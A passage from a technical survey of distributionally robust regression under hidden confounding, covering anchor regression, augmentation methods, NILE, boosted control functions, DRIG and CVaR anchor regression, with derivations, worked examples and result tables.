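$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - g^*(X))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[((\mathrm{Id} - P_A)h(X))^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_A h(X))^2\big],$$

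which is smallest at $h = 0$ for every $\gamma > 0$. The best predictor is thus the one that ordinary training aims for, however large $\gamma$ is. This remains true even if the clusters coincide with the actual hospitals. Any benefit from cluster anchors with a flexible network must come from better use of a limited sample.

Augmentation can supply a valid anchor in another way. Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, treat the parameter of the augmentation as the external variable, for instance the random angle $G$ by which someone rotates an image. Nothing in the data influences $G$, because the user draws it at random. The rotation must leave the true outcome function unchanged, and the copies keep their original outcomes, whereas ADA changes the outcomes too. Their training loss adds $\omega$ times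 the ordinary risk to the instrumental-variable risk:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \mathbb{E}[h(GX) \mid G])^2\big] + \omega\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - h(GX))^2\big].$$

For squared error, the first term equals a constant plus the mean square of $\mathbb{E}[r \mid G]$, where $r = Y - h(GX)$. Dividing the whole objective by $\omega$ gives the conditional-mean version of the anchor loss with $\gamma = 1 + 1/\omega$, for any predictor $h$. The outcome is independent of the angle, so the penalty pushes the average prediction to be equal at every angle. Akbar and colleagues show in a linear setting that adding the penalty reduces the bias from hidden confounding more than augmentation alone does, because it acts like a worst-case choice of augmentation.

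### What the ADA experiments found

Schneider and colleagues compared ADA with ordinary training and with C-Mixup, the strongest augmentation method for regression at the time. C-Mixup creates new examples by averaging pairs of observations with similar outcomes. The four data sets without a shift cover aircraft wing section noise (Airfoil), roadside air pollution (NO2), exchange rates and electricity use. In three shifted data sets, the test data come from groups absent from training. The tasks are to predict violent crime in other US states (Crime), the reaction delay of video-game players in other leagues (SkillCraft), and how strongly drugs bind to proteins in data from other years (DTI).

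The table gives root mean squared errors averaged over three runs, except for DTI, where it gives a correlation and higher is better. For C-Mixup, it includes both the results Schneider and colleagues got when they reran the method and the results its inventors reported.

| Data set | Ordinary training | C-Mixup, rerun | C-Mixup, as first reported | ADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 2.758 | 2.800 | 2.717 | 2.360 |
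| NO2 | 0.529 | 0.516 | 0.509 | 0.515 |
| Exchange rates | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| Electricity | 0.058 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.059 |
| Crime, average over states | 0.136 | 0.132 | 0.123 | 0.130 |
| Crime, worst state | 0.170 | 0.165 | 0.146 | 0.156 |
| SkillCraft, average over leagues | 6.147 | 6.216 | 5.201 | 5.301 |
| SkillCraft, worst league | 7.906 | 8.223 | 7.362 | 6.877 |
| DTI, average correlation | 0.483 | 0.474 | 0.498 | 0.493 |

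ADA reduced the error by about 14% relative to ordinary training on both Airfoil and SkillCraft. Schneider and colleagues round both gains to 15% and call the improvement on some other data sets marginal. A fourth shifted data set links the colour of clothing images to their rotation and reverses the link at test time. Schneider and colleagues report two different errors for ADA on this data set, 0.175 and 0.163. Ordinary training had an error of 0.164, so ADA was either worse or practically level.

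The SkillCraft gain is weaker evidence than it looks. The two figures for C-Mixup on this data set differ by 1.0, more than ADA's gain of 0.85, so details of the training setup matter as much as the method. Schneider and colleagues tuned the learning rate, batch size and number of training rounds for ADA, but reused published settings for C-Mixup and ordinary training. For the worst league, the standard deviation of ADA's error over the three runs was 1.27, larger than its gain of 1.03. The test also covers only three leagues.

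ADA could make more of a difference on SkillCraft, where the selected $\alpha = 4$ changed the distances to the cluster centres by factors between 0.5 and 2. On exchange rates and electricity, the selected $\alpha = 1.125$ changed them by at most about 6%, so the network trained on almost the original data. The lower error on exchange rates therefore probably comes from the new training settings or chance. None of these experiments used the states or leagues themselves as anchors, so they do not test anchor regression's main idea.

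On synthetic linear data and several small public data sets, ADA lowered the error when there were few training observations, but the advantage faded as the sample grew. On California house prices, the network without augmentation eventually did better. For ridge regression on the linear data, adding random noise to the outcomes worked about as well as ADA.

### Later work

Later work on augmentation uses ADA mainly as a baseline and drops its link to anchors. *RC-Mixup* (2024), for example, cites ADA as related work but builds on C-Mixup.

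Kaufman and Azencot (2024), in *First-Order Manifold Data Augmentation for Regression Learning*, reran ADA and got errors close to the published ones, such as 2.357 instead of 2.360 on Airfoil. Their own method, FOMA, treats covariates and outcomes as one table and shrinks the directions in which it varies least, which moves points towards a flat surface through the data. FOMA's error was 1.471 on Airfoil and 0.013 on exchange rates, where the rerun of ADA had an error of 0.022.

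*Curvature Enhanced Data Augmentation for Regression* (2025) introduces CEMS, which estimates the curvature of the data surface around each point and places the new examples on the curved surface. This addresses the error that ADA makes on $y = x^2$. On SkillCraft, the paper reports an average error of 5.142 and a worst-league error of 6.322 for CEMS, against 5.301 and 6.877 for ADA. The figures for the older methods come from their original papers, so differences in training setup may again account for part of the gap.

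## Predicting outside the range of the training covariates

Data augmentation creates new examples near the training data, but a strong shift can move the covariates much further, as in Bühlmann's simulation with boosted trees. The training support is the set of covariate values that can occur under the training distribution. Outside it, a model's predictions depend on how the functions in its class extrapolate.

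The values of a linear function on the support determine it everywhere, but those of a flexible function do not. Suppose $X = A + H$ and $Y = f(X) + H$, where the anchor $A$ and the hidden variable $H$ are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The covariate then always lies between −2 and 2. Compare two candidates for $f$:

$$f_1(x) = x, \qquad f_2(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{for } x \le 2, \\ x + 5(x - 2) & \text{for } x > 2. \end{cases}$$

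Both functions produce the same distribution of $X$, $Y$ and $A$ in training. If someone sets $X$ to 4, the average outcome is 4 under $f_1$ and 14 under $f_2$. Any prediction is at least 5 away from one of these averages, so in at least one case the mean squared error exceeds the noise variance by at least 25. A steeper $f_2$ can make this excess arbitrarily large.

### A definition of generalisation

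Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, work out when training data determine a good predictor for shifted data. Their model is

$$X = g(A) + \xi_X, \qquad Y = f(X) + \xi_Y, \qquad \xi_X = h_2(H, \varepsilon_X), \quad \xi_Y = h_1(H, \varepsilon_Y),$$

where $A$, $H$ and the noise terms are independent, and $\xi_X$ and $\xi_Y$ have mean zero. The hidden variable makes $\xi_X$ and $\xi_Y$ dependent. A model class $\mathcal{M}$ specifies which functions and noise distributions are possible, including a class $\mathcal{F}$ for $f$. A set $\mathcal{I}$ of interventions specifies the shifts. Each intervention replaces the equation for $X$ or for $A$ and leaves the equation for $Y$ unchanged.

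The training distribution admits generalisation to $\mathcal{I}$ if, for every $\epsilon > 0$, there is one function $f^*$ in $\mathcal{F}$ such that

$$\sup_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \mathbb{E}_{M(i)}\big[(Y - f^*(X))^2\big] \;\le\; \inf_{\hat f \in \mathcal{F}}\, \sup_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \mathbb{E}_{M(i)}\big[(Y - \hat f(X))^2\big] + \epsilon$$

for every model $M$ in the class that produces this training distribution. $M(i)$ is the model after intervention $i$. The same function must come close to the smallest worst-case risk in all these models, because the training data cannot distinguish between them. In the example above, no function does this for both $f_1$ and $f_2$.

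The model only has to describe the training and test distributions correctly. Its other causal implications can be wrong, so some covariates can be effects of the outcome. For example, if $X_2$ is a function of $Y$ plus noise, one can often rewrite the system in the form above.

### When the causal function is minimax optimal

For a predictor $\hat f$, let $d = f - \hat f$. Its risk under intervention $i$ is

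$$\mathbb{E}[\xi_Y^2] + \mathbb{E}_i[d(X)^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}_i[\xi_Y\, d(X)].$$

The causal function $f$ has $d = 0$, so its risk is $\mathbb{E}[\xi_Y^2]$ under every intervention. Another predictor can have lower risk only if the last term is negative, which means that the predictor uses the hidden confounding.

Some interventions remove the confounding by making $X$ independent of $H$, for example by setting $X$ to a fixed value. The last term is then zero, and every predictor has a risk of at least $\mathbb{E}[\xi_Y^2]$. Therefore, if $\mathcal{I}$ contains at least one such intervention, the causal function has the smallest worst-case risk. For linear predictors, the causal function is also the only minimax solution when the shifts are unbounded in every direction of the covariates.

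Under bounded shifts that preserve the confounding, a different function may be better than $f$, as the anchor solution was in the first linear worked example. Christiansen and colleagues show that if such a function's worst-case risk is no higher than that of $f$, its mean squared difference from $f$ is at most $4\,\mathrm{Var}(\xi_Y)$ under every intervention in the set. If the real shifts go beyond the assumed set, the function can be worse than $f$, and arbitrarily worse in the linear case.

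### Guarantees within the training support

If the interventions keep the covariates inside the training support, generalisation is possible under two conditions. First, the training data must identify $f$ on the support, for example because the anchor is a sufficiently strong instrument. Second, either at least one of the interventions must remove the confounding, or all of them must preserve it, for example by adding an independent shift to $X$.

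If all interventions preserve the confounding, the proof reconstructs the test distributions from the training data:

1. Since $f$ is known on the support, $\xi_Y = Y - f(X)$ is known for every observation.
2. The function $g(A)$ is the conditional mean of $X$ given $A$, so $\xi_X = X - g(A)$ is known too.
3. This gives the joint distribution of $A$, $\xi_X$ and $\xi_Y$, including the dependence that the hidden variable causes.
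4. A shift by $v$ changes the covariates to $g(A) + \xi_X + v$. As long as they stay in the support, $f$ gives the new outcomes.

One can therefore compute the worst-case risk of any predictor, including for nonlinear $f$, under shifts of any size that stay within the support. In principle, this is a finite-strength guarantee, but Christiansen and colleagues give no algorithm for finding the minimax predictor when it differs from $f$. They note that few such algorithms exist and name anchor regression as the one for linear models.

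Some form of this condition on the interventions is necessary. If an intervention sets $X$ to a multiple of $H$, its effect depends on the scale of $H$, which the training data do not determine. Any linear predictor other than the causal one can then be arbitrarily bad.

Identifying $f$ is sometimes unnecessary. For example, if the anchor is a hospital label and the test patients come from the same hospitals in different proportions, the training data already contain all the relevant distributions.

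### Impossibility outside the support

Christiansen and colleagues generalise the example of $f_1$ and $f_2$. Let $\mathcal{F}$ contain all continuous functions, and let the interventions satisfy the condition above but move $X$ into a region outside the support that has a non-empty interior. Then, for any predictor and any number $c$, some model with the same training distribution gives that predictor a worst-case risk at least $c$ above the minimum. This holds even if the training data identify $f$ on the support, because a continuous function can be changed outside the support without affecting the training data.

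A guarantee therefore requires an assumption about $\mathcal{F}$. It is enough that any two functions in $\mathcal{F}$ that agree on the support also agree everywhere. Linear functions satisfy this, as do linear combinations of a fixed set of known functions that are linearly independent on the support, and smooth functions that continue as straight lines outside it.

A limit on the slope of $f$ gives an approximate guarantee. Suppose no function in $\mathcal{F}$ has a slope steeper than $K$, and the interventions move the covariates at most a distance $\delta$ from the support. Two functions that agree on the support can then differ by at most $2K\delta$. If the interventions include one that removes the confounding, a predictor that equals $f$ on the support has a worst-case risk within

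$$4\delta^2K^2 + 4\delta K\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\xi_Y)}$$

of the minimum. For $K = 1$ and a noise variance of 1, the bound is 0.44 at $\delta = 0.1$ but 8 at $\delta = 1$, so it is useful only close to the support. From this perspective, Christiansen and colleagues see data augmentation as a way to enlarge the support.

Another difficulty is that $g$ may be unknown at new anchor values. Suppose $f$ is linear, $g$ can be any continuous function, and interventions set the anchor to values beyond those in training. If there is hidden confounding, any predictor other than $f$ can then have arbitrarily large risk. In the linear worked example, suppose the anchor is −1 or 1 in training and $X = g(A) + H$ replaces $X = A + H$, with $g(\pm 1) = \pm 1$. At an anchor value of 3, the anchor solution for $\gamma = 4$, with coefficient 1.2, has a risk of $0.64 + 0.04\,g(3)^2$. This is 1 if $g(3) = 3$ and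 36.64 if $g(3) = 30$, while the causal coefficient has a risk of 1 in both cases.

Christiansen and colleagues conclude that one cannot expect anchor regression to work in nonlinear models without strong restrictions on $g$. For a linear $f$, however, the conclusion depends on how one describes the shifts. The linear theorem limits the shift in the covariates, not the value of the anchor, and it still holds in this example for all covariate shifts with a second moment up to $\gamma$. But the training data do not determine which anchor values cause shifts of that size.

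Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) point out in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* that, even with a fully linear model, the training data may not determine the worst-case risk when test shifts go in directions absent from training.

### NILE: assuming a straight line beyond the data

Christiansen and colleagues turn the assumption of linear continuation into a method, the Nonlinear Intervention-robust Linear Extrapolator (NILE), for one covariate and one anchor. Between the smallest and largest training values, $a$ and $b$, the predictor is a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces. Outside this range it continues as a straight line with the slope that it has at the edge:

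$$f_\theta(x) = B(x)^\top\theta \;\text{ for } a \le x \le b, \qquad f_\theta(x) = B(b)^\top\theta + (x - b)\,B'(b)^\top\theta \;\text{ for } x > b,$$

and likewise below $a$. Here $B(x)$ lists the values of $k$ spline functions. Because $f_\theta$ has $k$ unknown coefficients, one instrument is not enough, so the method creates $k$ instruments by applying another set of spline functions $C$ to the anchor. With $\mathbf{B}$ and $\mathbf{C}$ for the matrices of these values, it minimises

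$$\|\mathbf{Y} - \mathbf{B}\theta\|^2 + \lambda\,\|P_\delta(\mathbf{Y} - \mathbf{B}\theta)\|^2 + \tau\int f_\theta''(x)^2\,dx, \qquad P_\delta = \mathbf{C}(\mathbf{C}^\top\mathbf{C} + \delta D)^{-1}\mathbf{C}^\top ,$$

where the matrix $D$ measures the curvature of functions of the anchor. If $\delta = \tau = 0$, this is the anchor loss with the functions $C$ as anchors and $\gamma = 1 + \lambda$. The smoothing in $P_\delta$ keeps the penalty from fitting too much noise, which would otherwise pull the solution towards least squares.

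NILE aims to estimate the causal function rather than protect against shifts of a given size, so it chooses $\lambda$ by a statistical test. It takes the smallest $\lambda$ at which the test no longer rejects the hypothesis that the residuals are unrelated to the anchor. This rule comes from PULSE, a method for linear instrumental-variable models that Jakobsen (2021) develops in his thesis, *Causality and Generalizability*. NILE sets $\delta$ and $\tau$ by cross-validation, then multiplies $\tau$ by $1 + \lambda$ to keep the degree of smoothing similar.

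As the sample grows, NILE's worst-case risk converges to the minimum under the following conditions:

- The true $f$ belongs to the spline class and continues linearly outside a known range that contains the training support.
- At least one intervention in the set removes the confounding, and the covariate's second moment stays bounded over the set.
- The anchor is an instrument, and the matrix $\mathbb{E}[C(A)B(X)^\top]$ has full rank.
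- The test detects every wrong coefficient vector in large samples, its statistic falls as $\lambda$ grows, and the chosen $\lambda$ is finite.

The rank condition rules out most discrete anchors. An anchor with $m$ values gives a matrix of rank at most $m$, so the 50 spline functions in the experiments require at least 50 different anchor values. The result also assumes that $\delta$, $\tau$ and the range $[a, b]$ are fixed, but the algorithm estimates them from the data.

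In the main simulation, with 200 observations per data set,

$$X = \alpha_A A + \alpha_H H + \alpha_\varepsilon \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = f(X) + 0.3H + 0.2\,\varepsilon_Y,$$

where $A$, $H$ and the noise terms are uniform between −1 and 1. The function $f$ varies at random over 100 models and is a straight line outside the central 90% of the covariate's distribution. The test interventions set $X$ to fixed values up to 2 in either direction. Christiansen and colleagues compared NILE with the same spline fitted without the anchor penalty and with NPREGIV, a nonparametric instrumental-variable method that makes no assumption about extrapolation.

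Without confounding, NILE was nearly identical to the spline without the penalty, and $\lambda$ was 0.015 on average. In two settings with increasing confounding, $\lambda$ rose to 2.4 and 5.1, which corresponds to roughly $\gamma = 3.4$ and $\gamma = 6.1$. NPREGIV was slightly better inside the support, but NILE was better under strong interventions. NILE's advantage over both alternatives grew with the strength of the instrument.

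These tests favour NILE because the true function continues linearly. When Christiansen and colleagues added curvature to $f$ outside the central range, the errors under strong interventions grew with the curvature, but linear extrapolation was still better than not extrapolating. However, the interventions go only modestly beyond the training range. In the paper's illustrative setting, the training covariate can reach about 1.4, so an intervention at 2 extends the range by less than half.

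NILE also had a smaller error than all four instrumental-variable methods it was compared with, including kernel and neural-network versions, on a standard test function without extrapolation. This was true even when NILE used only half of the data.

The method is practical only in low dimensions. Christiansen and colleagues describe an extension to several covariates but warn that the computation becomes burdensome even with a few.

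### Boosted control functions

Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Boosted Control Functions*, handle many covariates and do not require enough instruments to identify $f$. Their model is

$$X = M_0 A + V, \qquad Y = f_0(X) + U,$$

where $(U, V)$ has mean zero and is independent of the anchor. Hidden causes make $U$ and $V$ dependent. The anchor shifts the mean of the covariates linearly, and $f_0$ can have any shape. The anchor may also be a label, if the covariates have the same distribution in every hospital apart from a shift.

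Because $V = X - M_0A$ is the part of the covariates that the anchor does not explain, one can compute it from the training data. Econometricians use it to separate the effect of $X$ from the confounding:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, V] = f_0(X) + c(V), \qquad c(v) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid V = v].$$

The term $c(V)$ is the control function. It would help to predict $Y$, but $V$ is unknown at test time if the anchor is missing. Some combinations of the covariates, however, do not depend on the anchor at all. Let the columns of $R$ be a basis of all directions $r$ with $M_0^\top r = 0$. Then $R^\top X = R^\top V$, whatever the anchor does. The boosted control function adds the part of $c(V)$ that these combinations predict:

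$$f_\star(x) = f_0(x) + \mathbb{E}\big[c(V) \mid R^\top X = R^\top x\big].$$

The residual of $f_\star$ has the same distribution under every shift in the anchor. If the anchor moves the covariates in all directions, $f_\star$ equals $f_0$.

Here is an example adapted from the paper. Let $X_1 = A + V_1$, $X_2 = A + V_2$ and $Y = X_1 + V_1$, where $A$, $V_1$ and $V_2$ are independent standard normal variables. The difference $X_1 - X_2 = V_1 - V_2$ does not depend on the anchor, and the best prediction of $V_1$ from it is half the difference. This gives

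$$f_\star(x) = x_1 + \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2) = 1.5\,x_1 - 0.5\,x_2 .$$

The training data do not identify $f_0$ here, since $f_0(x) = x_1$ with $c(v) = v_1$ gives the same $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, V]$ as $f_0(x) = 2x_1 - x_2$ with $c(v) = v_2$. Both pairs give the same $f_\star$. The table gives the risk when the test anchor has second moment $s$.

| Predictor | $s = 1$ | $s = 4$ | $s = 9$ | $s = 25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
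| Least squares | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.22 | 3.00 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma = 4$ | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Boosted control function | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $f_0(x) = x_1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Smallest possible risk at this $s$ | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

In this linear case, the boosted control function is the limit of anchor regression as $\gamma \to \infty$. It has no strength parameter, so it loses some accuracy under moderate shifts.

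### The generalisation theorem and its conditions

Gnecco and colleagues prove that $f_\star$ has the smallest worst-case risk over all shifts in the anchor, under two assumptions. Functions in the class that agree on the training distribution must also agree under every test distribution, which again is an assumption about extrapolation. The set of shifts must also be strong enough that

$$\inf_P \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_P[c(V) \mid R^\top X] - \mathbb{E}_P[c(V) \mid X]\big)^2\Big] = 0 .$$

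The expectation is the amount by which the risk of $f_\star$ exceeds that of the best predictor for the distribution $P$. If it comes arbitrarily close to zero for some shifts, no predictor can have a worst-case risk below the constant risk of $f_\star$. In the example, the smallest possible risk is $s/(1 + 2s)$, which approaches 0.5 as $s$ grows. The expectation comes arbitrarily close to zero when the shifts include normal anchors with arbitrarily large variance and either $U$ and $V$ are jointly normal or $c$ is bounded and $V$ has a density. The theorem therefore covers unbounded shifts and does not give the best predictor for a shift of limited size.

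The training data must also determine $f_\star$. Gnecco and colleagues prove that they do in two settings. In the first, the anchor is continuous, $f_0$ and $c$ are differentiable, and the support of $(V, A)$ is convex. In the second, the anchor is discrete, $c$ is linear, and enough pairs of environments have overlapping covariates.

A model in the paper shows why overlap matters. Let $X = A + V$ and $Y = V + U$, with $U$ and $V$ uniform between −1 and 1, and let the anchor $A$ be −1 or 1 in training. Then $X$ is negative when $A = -1$ and positive when $A = 1$. The function that equals $x + 1$ for negative $x$ and $x - 1$ for positive $x$ therefore recovers $V$. Its residual is $U$, which is independent of the anchor, so the function satisfies even the strict independence condition of HSIC-X. The function's training risk is 1/3, against 2/3 for the correct $f_0 = 0$. But if it stays constant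 outside the training range and the anchor moves to 3, its risk rises to 5/3, while that of $f_0$ is still 2/3.

### Experiments with boosted control functions

The estimator first regresses the covariates on the anchors to get $M_0$, its rank and $V$. It then alternates between regressing the outcome on $V$ and on $X$, subtracting the other part each time, and finally regresses the estimated $c(V)$ on $R^\top X$. These steps work with any regression method. A separate simulation confirms that the directions in $R$ are hard to estimate when the anchor has only a weak effect in some direction.

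The main simulation had 10 covariates, 5 anchors and 1,000 observations, and the standard deviation of the test anchors ranged from 1 to 10 times the training value. The estimator used random forests for $f_0$ and for the invariant part. Its error stayed nearly constant over this range, close to that of the exact $f_\star$ and below that of $f_0$. An ordinary random forest was better without a shift when the anchors moved the covariates in many directions, but much worse under strong shifts. The true $f_0$ in this simulation was a decision tree, so the forest's flat extrapolation was correct here.

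Gnecco and colleagues also predicted house prices for 20,640 areas in California from seven covariates, such as income and average temperature, with latitude and longitude as anchors. They trained gradient-boosted trees on some regions and tested them on others. The boosted control function had a lower error than ordinary boosting on three splits, including training on the north and testing on the south. The two methods performed similarly on the other splits and on held-out data from the training regions. They repeated each split ten times with different random samples from the same regions, so the repetitions give little evidence about how the method would do on other geographical shifts.

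### Effects of the anchor that bypass the covariates

Linear anchor regression allows the anchor to act directly on the outcome and on the hidden variables, but NILE does not, because it relies on the anchor being an instrument.

Boosted control functions lie in between. They allow a direct linear effect $\beta^\top A$ on the outcome if $\beta$ is a combination of the rows of $M_0$, which always holds when the anchors move the covariates in as many independent directions as there are anchors. For example, if $X = A + V$ and $Y = X + A/2 + U$, one can substitute $A = X - V$ and get

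$$Y = 1.5X + (U - V/2).$$

The method then uses $f_0(x) = 1.5x$. The residual of $f_0$ does not change when the anchor shifts, although $f_0$ is not the causal effect of $X$.

| | Anchor regression (linear) | NILE | Boosted control functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the anchor on the covariates | Linear | Any shape, if strong enough to identify $f$ | Linear, or linear in known functions of the anchor |
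| Direct effect on the outcome | Any linear effect | None | Linear, if the condition on $\beta$ holds |
| Shifts | Limited by $\gamma$ | At least one removes the confounding | Arbitrarily strong |
| Outside the training support | Linear predictor | Straight line from the edge | Class in which training values determine the function |

The condition on $\beta$ fails if an anchor changes the outcome but none of the covariates, for example when hospitals measure the outcome with differently calibrated devices. In that case no function of the covariates has an invariant residual, and every predictor's risk grows without limit as the shift grows. The guarantee of linear anchor regression still holds, but its penalty cannot remove this part of the error.

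## A robust linear model on a learned nonlinear representation

One way to keep the finite-strength guarantee of linear anchor regression on nonlinear data is to transform the covariates so that the data follow a linear model, then fit the robust linear predictor to the transformed covariates.

Let $\phi^*$ map the $d$ covariates to $k \le d$ numbers $Z = \phi^*(X)$, called latent variables because nobody observes them directly. Suppose that, under a shift $v$,

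$$\begin{pmatrix} Z \\ Y \end{pmatrix} = B \begin{pmatrix} Z \\ Y \end{pmatrix} + \varepsilon + v ,$$

where $v$ is independent of the mean-zero noise $\varepsilon$, and the shift changes neither $B$ nor $\phi^*$. Hidden causes make the components of $\varepsilon$ correlated. The residual of a predictor $b^\top\phi^*(X)$ is then $w_b^\top(\varepsilon + v)$ for some vector $w_b$, and the rest of the linear proof applies unchanged.

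For example, let $X = e^Z$ be a person's income, with $Z = A + H$ and $Y = Z + H$. This is the first worked example of linear anchor regression, with $\log X$ in place of $X$. At $\gamma = 4$ the best predictor is $1.2\log X$, and its worst-case risk is 0.80. The theorem covers shifts that raise everyone's log income by up to 2, which multiplies incomes by up to 7.4.

Kernel features lack this property because the same change in $x$ does not add the same vector to everyone's $(x, x^2)$. In the income example, every real number is the logarithm of some income, so any shift in $Z$ corresponds to a possible change in $X$.

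### DRIG: shifts in means and variances

Any linear method with a robustness theorem can serve as the second step. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, propose one that also uses differences in variance between environments. They call it DRIG, for Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients. In their linear model, the whole noise vector $\varepsilon^e$ may have a different distribution in each environment $e$. Let $S^e$ be its second moment and $R_e(b)$ the expected squared error in that environment. One environment, numbered 0, serves as the reference, and its noise must be the smallest in every direction, $S^0 \preceq S^e$. The loss is

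$$L_\gamma(b) = R_0(b) + \gamma \sum_e \omega^e\,\big(R_e(b) - R_0(b)\big),$$

with positive weights $\omega^e$ that sum to 1. At $\gamma = 0$ this is least squares on the reference environment, and at $\gamma = 1$ it is least squares on the pooled data.

The risk in an environment is $R_e(b) = w_b^\top S^e w_b$, so the loss equals $w_b^\top K w_b$ with

$$K = S^0 + \gamma \sum_e \omega^e\,(S^e - S^0).$$

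If a vector $v$ replaces the noise at test time, the risk is $w_b^\top\,\mathbb{E}[vv^\top]\,w_b$, so DRIG minimises the worst-case risk over all $v$ with $\mathbb{E}[vv^\top] \preceq K$. This $v$ replaces the entire noise, whereas in the anchor theorem it replaces only the anchor's contribution.

If the environments differ only in their means, the variances cancel in $R_e(b) - R_0(b)$, leaving the squared mean residual. DRIG and anchor regression then have the same loss if the reference environment has anchor value zero and $\omega^e$ is the share of data from environment $e$. When the shifts also change variances, DRIG's set contains the anchor regression set for every $\gamma \geq 1$. With two environments, anchor regression can extend its protection in at most two directions, but DRIG can do so in every direction if all variables shifted in training.

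An example from Shen and colleagues shows the difference. Let $Y = 2X + \varepsilon_Y$, where $X = \varepsilon_X$ in the reference environment and $X = \varepsilon_X + \delta$ in the other environment. The noise terms each have variance 1, their covariance is 0.5, and $\delta$ is normal with mean 0.5 and variance 1. Most of the shift is therefore in the variance. The table gives the risk with unlimited training data when a new shift with second moment $s$ replaces $\delta$.

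| Predictor | Coefficient | $s = 0$ | $s = 1.25$ | $s = 3.125$ | $s = 12.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, reference only | 2.50 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.53 | 3.88 |
| Least squares, pooled | 2.31 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 1.97 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma = 5$ | 2.24 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| DRIG, $\gamma = 5$ | 2.12 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| Causal | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

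At $\gamma = 5$, DRIG covers shifts up to $s = 3.125$ and has the lowest risk of any linear predictor at that limit. Anchor regression responds only to the difference in means, so its coefficient stays close to that of pooled least squares.

The reference condition is demanding because it requires one environment to have the least noise in every direction. Shen and colleagues relax it to require only a group of environments with clearly weaker interventions than the rest. In an intensive-care example, they predicted the heart rate of 67 patients in a Boston hospital using data from 784 patients in four US regions. The reference condition does not hold in these data, but DRIG had a lower error than anchor regression, which did not improve on pooled least squares. This is weak evidence because the test set was small and came from a single hospital.

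If some data from the test environment are available, a variant called DRIG-A chooses $\gamma$ and the weights to match the combined second moments of the training data to those of the test data as closely as possible. It can do this using only unlabelled covariates.

### CVaR anchor regression: rare shifts

Anchor regression and DRIG both average over environments, so a large shift that occurs in only a few of them has little influence on the set of shifts they cover. Londschien's CVaR anchor regression replaces the average in the penalty with an average over the worst cases. For environments with data shares $w_e$, mean residuals $\mu_e(b)$ and residual variances $\sigma_e^2(b)$, it minimises

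$$\sum_e w_e\,\sigma_e^2(b) + \gamma\, \max_q \sum_e q_e\,\mu_e(b)^2, \qquad \sum_e q_e = 1, \quad 0 \le q_e \le \frac{w_e}{\alpha}.$$

The maximum is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data. At $\alpha = 1$ the weights $q_e$ must equal $w_e$, which gives ordinary anchor regression.

For each allowed reweighting $q$ of the training data, the linear theorem gives a set of shifts bounded by $\gamma$ times the reweighted second moment. CVaR anchor regression minimises the worst-case risk over the union of these sets, and its loss equals that risk for every $b$.

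In Londschien's first example, two hidden variables affect both the covariates and the outcome:

$$X = \delta + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = H_1 + H_2 + \varepsilon_Y .$$

The shift $\delta$ is $\pm(1, 0)$ for 90% of the data and $\pm(0, 3)$ for the other 10%. The average second moment is 0.9 in both directions, so anchor regression needs $\gamma = 10$ to cover the rare shift. It then also covers shifts of size 3 in the first direction, three times as large as any in training. CVaR anchor regression with $\alpha = 0.1$ covers the rare shift at $\gamma = 1$. With unlimited data, the risks are:

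| Predictor | Risk under the common shifts | Risk under the rare shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma = 10$ | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| CVaR anchor regression, $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 3.45 | 2.45 |

The CVaR version has a lower risk than anchor regression on both parts of the data. But if the shifts are Gaussian, or more generally elliptical, it gives the same predictor as ordinary anchor regression with a larger $\gamma$, and its estimates vary more between samples. In Londschien's three simulated designs, where the shifts are not elliptical, a smaller $\alpha$ reduced both the median and the 90th percentile of the risk with at least 1,000 training observations.

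DRIG treats extra noise in one environment as a shift that could grow further at test time. By contrast, CVaR anchor regression reweights only the mean residuals, so an environment does not get more weight just because its outcomes are noisy.

Londschien also tested the method on New York taxi fares, with the 261 pickup zones as environments. The models trained on about 6 million trips from July 2019 and predicted about 200,000 trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. For linear models, boosted trees and a small neural network, lowering $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ together reduced the average error in the worst tenth of zones and left the mean error over all zones about the same.

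To deal with the problem of small batches, the network experiment draws 32 trips from every zone for each batch of 8,352 and corrects the bias of the squared mean residuals. The network also has too few weights, roughly 10,000, to memorise its more than 5 million training trips. The runs with $\alpha = 1$ use the ordinary anchor loss, so a direct test of that loss on a neural network does exist, contrary to the earlier section on neural networks. The robustness theorem does not cover the boosted trees or the network.

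### Why an affine copy of the latent variables is enough

If $\phi^*$ is unknown, one has to learn it from the data, which cannot determine it completely. A representation describes the data equally well after one adds a constant to a latent variable, rescales it or mixes it linearly with the others. The robust predictor is the same for all these representations.

Suppose that the learned map is $\hat\phi(x) = N\phi^*(x) + m$ for an invertible matrix $N$ and a vector $m$. Such a map is affine, and a method that recovers $\phi^*$ in this form achieves affine identifiability. The noise has mean zero, so the mean of $\hat\phi(X)$ in the reference environment is $m$. After subtracting it,

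$$b^\top\big(\hat\phi(x) - m\big) = b^\top N\,\phi^*(x) = (N^\top b)^\top \phi^*(x).$$

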